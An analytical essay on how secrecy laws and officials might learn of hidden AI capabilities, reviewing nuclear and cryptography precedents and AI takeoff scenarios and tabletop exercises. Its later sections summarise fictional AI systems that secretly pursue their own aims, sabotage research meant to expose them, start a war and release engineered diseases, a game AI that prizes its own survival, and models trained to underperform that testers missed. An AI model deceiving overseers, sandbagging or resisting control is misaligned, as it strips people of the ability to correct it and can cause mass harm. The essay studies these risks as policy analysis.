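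In 1969, Brueckner told the AEC what he was doing, and officials ordered him and Siegel to stop. The idea resembled the design of the hydrogen bomb, which Brueckner knew from earlier government work. A government laboratory at Livermore, California, had also been studying laser fusion in secret since about 1960. The AEC's *Classification Bulletin WNP-35* (July 1970) listed even theoretical calculations of this kind of compression as secret restricted data. The commission eventually let KMS continue under its security rules.

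Accounts differ on how officials treated KMS. The historian Alex Wellerstein's *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (2008) records that Brueckner remembered a delay of only a few months and thought the commission had been strict but fair, though Wellerstein adds that letters from the time give a different impression. Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), based on a talk by Wellerstein, says that officials threatened Brueckner with jail. In 1972 they let a Livermore physicist, John Nuckolls, publish the basic method, and KMS lost much of its advantage. Brueckner was upset because the article contained things that secrecy rules had stopped him from saying. He applied for one patent in July 1970 and did not receive it until October 1981.

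The owners of SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers, put up less resistance. Australian scientists developed it in 1992, and their company later worked with an American partner. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) declared parts of it to be "privately generated restricted data". According to Secrecy News (2001), an FAS newsletter, the owners did not contest the decision. FAS at first called this the only such case, but corrected this after the department's head of classification recalled at least one other, also involving lasers.

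Under the department's procedures, research on new enrichment methods becomes classified only once it shows a reasonable potential for producing practical quantities of material. The developer will usually be the first to know when research reaches that point, so officials depend partly on the developer to tell them.

The SILEX decision also became public. After public interest groups objected to classifying private work at all, the Department of Energy adopted a rule in 1998 that only the secretary or deputy secretary could classify it, in writing and with a public notice. The notice makes it harder for officials to abuse the power, but rivals and foreign governments can also learn from it which private technology Washington thinks is important. If a similar rule applied to AI, classifying a company's discovery would reveal that the company had made one.

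### Ciphers and the hydrogen bomb article

In April 1978 the patent office issued secrecy orders on two cryptographic inventions at the NSA's request. One was a cipher device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The other was a cheap voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle planned to sell. Protests and press coverage followed. The government withdrew the order on Davida's device in June and the one on the scrambler in October, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

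The NSA had disagreed internally about the scrambler. Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes an agency history saying that neither the research directorate nor the directorate that protects American communications wanted to classify it. A senior official noted that Nicolai had used well-known techniques. The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, considered asking Congress for new powers over cryptography but settled for a scheme in which researchers voluntarily showed the NSA their papers before publication. The scheme lasted about a decade and collapsed as commercial cryptography grew.

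The born-secret doctrine came before a court in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government heard about the article because a reviewer passed on a draft, and the magazine then sent the text to the Energy Department to check. In March a federal judge temporarily banned publication. That September a newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine published the article about eight months after the government first saw it, and no higher court ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional.

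Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he did, because export rules treated encryption software as a weapon. He sued in 1995, and the trial judge held that computer source code is a form of speech. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal appeals court ruled two to one in May 1999 that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The court then withdrew that ruling to hear the case again before more judges. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, so the ruling never became a binding precedent. Later that year another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

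### How a company can avoid both laws

In each of these disputes, someone outside government gave officials the information they then tried to restrict. Brueckner reported his results, Davida and Nicolai applied for patents, and Bernstein asked for permission. Like the known leaks from AI companies, these cases exclude any secrets officials never learned about, but they show that the two laws do little to uncover secrets.

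An AI company can avoid the Invention Secrecy Act by never applying for a patent. Model weights and mathematical results are poor candidates for patents. A new training method may qualify, but the company can keep it as a trade secret and not have to describe it to anyone. The main risk used to be that a rival would invent the same method, patent it and demand payment. Since 2011, a company that has used a process commercially in the United States for at least a year before the rival's application can usually keep using it, even if that use was only internal.

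The act is also ineffective once an invention has been published. In 1979 the NSA's director said that if one inventor had published in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". Nestor points out that American inventors can publish first and still apply for a patent within a year. The act therefore works best against people who want a patent but haven't published, and a company hiding its best model is unlikely to want a patent.

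An order would also do less harm to such a company than it did to Nicolai, who needed customers. Secrecy orders restrict disclosure but not use, so a company could keep using a secret training method with the researchers who already knew it, and anyone who leaked it could go to prison. If one agency and the company both wanted to keep a discovery quiet, an order would help them.

The born-secret doctrine applies even to a company that has filed no patent application, but it covers only nuclear information. If a model produced a workable nuclear bomb design, the design would be restricted data. The government might argue that the model's weights were also restricted data if anyone who had them could easily extract the design, but no court has considered this. The law gives companies a reason to involve officials, because their own staff can't safely check whether a model's answers about nuclear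 weapons are correct. Anthropic began testing its models with the government's nuclear weapons agency in 2024. Such tests could alert the agency to an unreleased model, but the agency would be looking for nuclear knowledge and might never learn that the model could speed up AI research.

Export law is broader. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, just before companies had to start complying. Even if the rule had taken effect, a company that kept its model in American data centres would not have needed an export licence.

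### Proposals to extend the secrecy laws

People have proposed extending these laws to other fields before. Nestor cites a 2001 article by James Parrett that recommended secrecy orders for dangerous biotechnology. In December 2026, the NSA was considering getting a first look at codebreaking discoveries, which would go further because it would not depend on a patent application.

A born-secret law for AI would be much harder to draft than the nuclear one. In 1946 few people outside government projects could do research on atomic bombs. Thousands of people around the world now work on AI, many of them foreign citizens employed by American companies, and the same training methods can be used for medicine or cyberattacks. Wellerstein told an audience in 2014 that the early Cold War model had become inadequate even for nuclear technology as more countries and companies entered the field. A broad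 ban on sharing AI research would also deter the outsiders who notice and report odd behaviour by AI systems.

Congress could copy the Atomic Energy Act's duty to report without its ban on disclosure. But the Act's 180-day deadline is more than three times the seven weeks documented for Anthropic's Model 2, so a useful deadline would probably have to be a few weeks.

Any ban on publication would face a First Amendment challenge. American courts are most hostile to prior restraint, a ban imposed before anyone has spoken. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Nestor asks how the government could justify silencing an inventor over information it never owned when it could not suppress its own documents. But Nestor accepts that some threats are serious enough to justify a secrecy order, and that the act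 as a whole may be constitutional.

Inventors have found it very hard to get a court to decide whether secrecy orders violate their right to speak. In *Damnjanovic v. United States Department of the Air Force* (2015), the inventors of a defence against heat-seeking missiles argued that one had done so, but the court would not hear the argument because the order was no longer in force. If they had sued earlier, the government could have tried to stop the case by claiming that it would expose state secrets.

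The First Amendment would protect some AI discoveries better than others. A proof or a paper on training methods is plainly speech. Bernstein won partly because programmers read source code to exchange ideas. Nobody reads billions of model weights that way, so a company would have a weaker claim to publish them.

A company that wants to hide its model might claim a right to stay silent. In September 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. An AI company could cite that decision to challenge a new reporting requirement, but its case would probably be weak if the requirement covered only facts, such as a model's test results, and the reports stayed confidential.

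### Whether fear of seizure discourages disclosure

The 1980 House report warned that inventors outside defence had to either publish without protection or apply for a patent, thereby "risking Government confiscation of their ideas". If AI companies believe that officials will take over whatever they report, secrecy laws could make hidden systems more common.

The best evidence that inventors respond to this risk comes from the Second World War, when the patent office issued about 11,000 secrecy orders. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross found that companies affected by the orders moved their patenting into other fields. The shift lasted until at least 1960, although the government had lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. The orders also slowed later inventions that built on the secret ones. The study measures patents, so it can't show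 how often companies kept working on the same technology without telling anyone. Still, it suggests that brief compulsory secrecy can make companies wary for many years.

Some people in the AI industry already fear something similar. The investor Marc Andreessen said in December 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him the government had once classified whole areas of physics and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. He has given the only detailed account of that conversation, and by then he supported Trump. He said such meetings had influenced his choice of candidate, which is a different reaction from hiding research.

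Outright seizure would be legally difficult. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and in 1984 the Court held that such property can include trade secrets. But KMS lost much of its lead without a seizure. A long pause, or a decision to let a government laboratory publish first, could do the same to an AI company.

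Whether a company reports a discovery depends on what officials would do if it did and how likely they are to find out if it doesn't. Suppose the company estimates a 20% chance of losing control of the discovery if it reports it. If it hides the discovery, it estimates a 30% chance that officials will find out and a 50% chance that they will take control if they do. Hiding the discovery then carries a 15% chance of losing control, which is lower than the 20% chance from reporting it.

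Now suppose the government reliably paid 75% of the value, but only to companies that had reported. The average cost of reporting would fall to 5%, and the company would do better to report. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how fair compensation can encourage disclosure even if the chance of detection stays the same. The Invention Secrecy Act promises compensation, and inventors who break an order forfeit it, but the promise encourages few people to report if they expect never to be paid.

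In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told officials about their cryptography findings, although no secrecy law clearly required them to. This is some evidence that they did not strongly fear seizure. But they also needed secure encryption for their own systems, and attackers could have exploited the weaknesses if someone else had found them first. A company that had discovered a much faster way to train models would have less to gain from telling the government and more to lose if officials shared the method with a rival.

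## What takeoff scenarios and exercises assume about government knowledge

Whether a company tells officials about a discovery depends partly on how it expects them to react. For more than a decade, writers have guessed at that reaction in takeoff scenarios, which are stories about how AI might reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at everything. Writers of these scenarios have to choose who tells whom, and when, and readers can compare those choices with what has happened since. Because the writers decide what the officials in the story know, a scenario isn't evidence that real officials would know it.

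### Bostrom and Aschenbrenner

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to achieving superintelligence. Intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking for such projects at the time, but he thought they would start once respected scientists believed that superintelligence was near. He thought it would then be fairly easy to watch only the leading projects, because there would be few of them and their researchers leave a trail of papers and conference talks.

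Bostrom also gave reasons why a state might miss a project. An ordinary software business could serve as a front, and only skilled people reading its code could tell the difference. Breakthroughs are hard to forecast, and officials might avoid the subject if it became associated with hype. He also thought AI research would be hard to monitor because it needed only a personal computer. That no longer holds for leading developers, which use hundreds of thousands of chips. A front is still plausible, because a company that sells AI can train a hidden model in the same data centres as its public ones.

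Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. He expected AI to automate AI research by about 2027 and then compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. In his scenario, national security officials start taking AI seriously around 2026 or 2027 because it has become so profitable and so obviously powerful, not because they uncover a secret. The shift is sudden, like governments' response to Covid in March 2020. By 2027 or 2028 the government is running AI development, with the leading companies as partners and a few hundred researchers in a secure facility.

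Aschenbrenner both predicted this and wanted it. By December 2026, officials had voluntary agreements with several companies but no joint project, so he was right that officials would become interested. It is too early to judge the rest of his prediction.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes in much more detail who in government knows what. Kokotajlo has argued elsewhere that a company with a secret AGI would tell the president, and this scenario works the idea out month by month. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind.

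In January 2027 OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2, which triples the speed of the company's research on better algorithms. OpenBrain decides not to release it. The only people who know what Agent-2 can do are a small group at the company, a few dozen US officials, and the Chinese spies who infiltrated OpenBrain years earlier. In February OpenBrain presents the model to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the government's AI testers, because the executive branch is almost the only body that could stop the company and might find out anyway.

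The officials are most interested in hacking. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, but the president decides against taking over OpenBrain. China then steals the model. OpenBrain's own monitoring system detects the unusual transfer and the company tells the White House, so officials again depend on OpenBrain for the news.

By May the president has seen an early version of the next model, Agent-3. A Defense Department contract now requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models, and some employees who worry about AI safety lose their posts because they might become whistleblowers. Britain's AI testers don't know about the model, because OpenBrain promised to show them its models before deployment but defined deployment as release outside the company. California's real transparency reports have the same gap, since they don't cover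 models that are used only inside a company.

The White House grasps the situation only in August. Officials had easily dismissed a doubling or tripling of research speed as the equivalent of hiring good assistants. In October a whistleblower gives the New York Times an internal OpenBrain memo warning that the company's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against it. The public learns of Agent-4, Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company representatives to oversee OpenBrain.

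The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company continues at nearly full speed and humans lose control. In the other, it slows down and humans stay in charge. Officials have the same information when the endings split, so the outcome depends on how they act on inconclusive evidence.

### What a six-month delay costs

OpenBrain briefs the government in February, and the White House needs until August to understand what this means. How much progress OpenBrain makes in the meantime depends on the assumed speed of research. The table below estimates this progress by multiplying the length of each period by the story's figure for OpenBrain's speed, which is held constant until the story gives a new one. It covers only better algorithms, since the company's supply of chips grows at the normal rate.

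| Period in 2027 | Speed of research on algorithms | Months of ordinary progress | Main event |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 3 times normal | 6 | OpenBrain briefs officials on Agent-2 |
| March–May | 4 times | 12 | The president sees an early Agent-3 |
| June–July | 10 times | 20 | OpenBrain announces AGI and releases a smaller version of Agent-3 |
| August | 25 times | 25 | The White House grasps what is happening |
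| September | 50 times | 50 | Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them |

OpenBrain makes 113 months of ordinary progress in nine months, and two-thirds of it comes in August and September. From January through July, it makes 38 months of progress. METR's estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times the ordinary pace, which would produce about 13 months of progress over the same seven months.

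The early speeds in AI 2027 have held up fairly well. OpenBrain works at 1.5 times the normal speed in early 2026 and twice the normal speed by the time Agent-2 arrives. METR's estimate falls between the two, although it measures something slightly different. The later speeds are guesses. AI 2027 calls its forecast much less grounded after 2026 and says progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

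That range is wide enough to change whether the government has time to act. In the ending where the race continues, superintelligence arrives in December, ten months after the February briefing. A government that needed six months to understand the briefing would have 44 months left to act if everything took five times as long. If everything happened five times faster, superintelligence would arrive after two months, four months before the government understood the briefing.

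Bostrom had similarly argued that in a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days, people might notice nothing unusual until it was too late to respond. A takeoff lasting decades would leave time for new institutions. He thought an intermediate takeoff, lasting months or years, would give people some chance to respond but little time to prepare. Both Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo's team assume a takeoff of that length. Their disagreement about the government is largely about whether it can finish work in months that normally takes it years.

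### Secrets the company does not know

In August 2027 OpenBrain assures the president that its systems are fully obedient, but it is wrong, and Agent-4 soon begins sabotaging the research that might expose it. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), a story by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, centers on a company that is similarly mistaken about its own model. The company, OpenEye, uses its model U3 to do its research, and U3 develops aims of its own while appearing to behave well. U3 eventually helps start a war between the United States and China and releases engineered diseases.

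OpenEye could tell officials everything it believes about U3 and still mislead them. A whistleblower, an auditor or an FBI informant could pass on only what people at the company had noticed. Officials would have to study the model itself, but British testers have already failed to identify models their colleagues had deliberately trained to underperform. Clymer's story shows that a government could have full access to a company's staff and records and still not know the most important fact about a model. The story is meant to show that such a takeover is possible, so it gives no reason to think models like U3 are common.

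### AI 2040

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. Unlike the group's earlier story, *AI 2040* is a recommendation, in which the American government follows the group's advice. Superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that the new 2030 date reflects uncertainty about timing, and that he expects superintelligence sooner.

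*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the earlier story, describes a scenario in which Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little. The government acts after several "Mythos moments", in which new models shock officials as Claude Mythos did. Officials learn about internal systems slowly this way, because a company has to show each model to someone first.

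Under the agreement, both countries move nearly all their AI chips into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Kokotajlo's team estimates that officials could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to cause an intelligence explosion. Of the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten reported, 1.5% would be about 300,000, but they expected about a million to remain unaccounted for. A secret project with more chips would presumably need less time.

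In this story, officials can independently check what a company is doing only after two rival governments reach a very ambitious agreement. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he regrets that nothing important happens in the story before that agreement. He now thinks strong domestic rules would probably come first and make a deal with China easier.

Others doubt that companies or politicians would accept the plan. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee supports the goal but expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, because full openness would destroy the value of the companies' secrets. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the plan leaves the companies in private hands, and thought a government takeover more likely.

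The remedies differ partly because their proponents fear different things. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post that sorts possible failures, notes that some dangers are a reason to restrict the best models to governments and trusted parties. The danger of concentrated power is a reason to make both companies and governments more open about what they use internally. A rule that lets only a few officials know about a hidden model would help with the dangers that call for restriction but make the danger of concentrated power worse.

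### Games with human players

Exercises are a somewhat better guide than stories to how officials might react, because players can surprise the game's designer. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes one exercise, Intelligence Rising, which usually has four teams representing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours.

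Kokotajlo's team runs a game based on its 2027 story. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a session with about a dozen players, whose roles included a president, a chief of staff and a single representative of the whole AI safety movement. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, during which AI improved at the pace set in the story. Adler played the AI. A dice roll determined its values, making it willing to put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests.

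Both games are about the arrival of powerful AI, so the people who play the government know from the start that it is coming and never have to discover that a project exists. The games can show how officials might bargain with a company or misjudge an AI, but not how likely officials are to detect a secret project.

The research organisation RAND runs shorter exercises for people closer to government. By October 2025 it had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios, according to Girven, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours for each exercise. In many exercises they play the president's senior security advisers, who receive a briefing on a crisis, discuss it, and hear how it has developed.

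*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first read intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support. Players learned of this from the company itself, and their main difficulty was judging whether its claim was true. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to act aggressively and bypass normal procedures. Players' estimates of how long the government had to respond depended on how they defined AGI.

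In a second RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, the government starts with less information. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players don't know who did it and have to choose between incompatible responses, because an attack by China would call for military preparations against it, while a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China. A week later in the story, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and have spread around the world.

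Players concluded that the government would need information from the owners of affected networks, and probably experts from AI companies, to identify such an attacker. Two real incidents in 2026 support this, because the crucial information came from companies rather than intelligence agencies. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack about nine days after it began, close to the week in RAND's scenario. Australia waited 83 days to hear about the Medicare breach.

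Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. In one run, only one of 12 players had worked in government. Later exercises have involved more people with real authority. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of a biological scenario with 119 participants, including senior officials. The capabilities that came out of those discussions included better monitoring of how AI spreads and more intelligence gathering. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran similar sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which they describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

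### Comparing the assumptions with 2026

| Scenario or exercise | Who in government learns, and when | How they learn | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Intelligence agencies, if they are looking | By watching well-funded projects and known researchers | The state takes over, or misses the project |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Security officials, around 2026 or 2027 | From obvious progress and high revenue | A government-led project by 2027 or 2028 |
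| *AI 2027* | A few dozen officials in January 2027; Congress learns of Agent-4 in October | Company briefings, then a press leak | The White House understands in August and sets up a committee in October |
| Clymer, 2025 | Nobody learns the model's aims in time | No channel reveals them | War and engineered disease |
| *AI 2040* | The government as a whole, in the late 2020s | Repeated shocks from new models, later inspections | A deal with China and a delay until 2040 |
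| Game based on the 2027 story | The president's team, from the first round | The game's premise | Depends on the players |
| RAND, Two Moonshots | The president's advisers, once a company claims AGI | The company asks for help | Players struggle to judge the claim |
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | The same advisers, a week after an attack | An intelligence briefing | Players must respond before they know the culprit |
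| Actual events of 2026 | Senior officials, the NSA and CAISI, often weeks or months before the public | Company briefings and voluntary tests | Pauses, access limits and a voluntary accord |

Most of these authors expect the executive branch to learn about new capabilities before the public does, usually from the company itself. This happened in 2026 when Anthropic warned officials about Mythos, and again when three companies reported their cryptography findings. The authors' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kokotajlo helped write two of the scenarios and he and Aschenbrenner had both worked at OpenAI. Only Bostrom gives much attention to a project whose leaders want to hide it from the state entirely.

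The scenarios and exercises disagree about whether officials would understand in time. Aschenbrenner expects them to recognize what is happening and take charge, Kokotajlo's team has them catch up about half a year after the briefing, and RAND's players found that they could not judge a company's claims without technical help. Events in 2026 moved faster than the half-year delay in the Kokotajlo team's scenario. Anthropic was warning top officials about Mythos by the end of March, and President Trump signed his order on testing AI models about nine weeks later, on 2 June. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120.

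But those measures were about hacking, which also gets officials' attention in the 2027 story while they underestimate automated research. Officials already had agencies, experts and laws for dealing with cyberattacks, so a quick response to hacking risks is weak evidence that they would react as quickly to a model that was mainly good at designing its successor.

Real frontier developers also had closer rivals than OpenBrain does. Several companies released strong models within weeks of one another, so officials could learn from one developer roughly what the others might have. Because OpenBrain leads by three to nine months, the government depends much more on OpenBrain itself for information. In a scenario with close rivals, officials would probably have better information but might have less time before somebody released a dangerous model.

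Vice President JD Vance has read the 2027 story, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo. An official who has read it has a reason to ask companies what they are running internally. Executives can also learn from the story, in which rivals demand regulation in July 2027 to slow OpenBrain down and fail because OpenBrain won the president's support months earlier.
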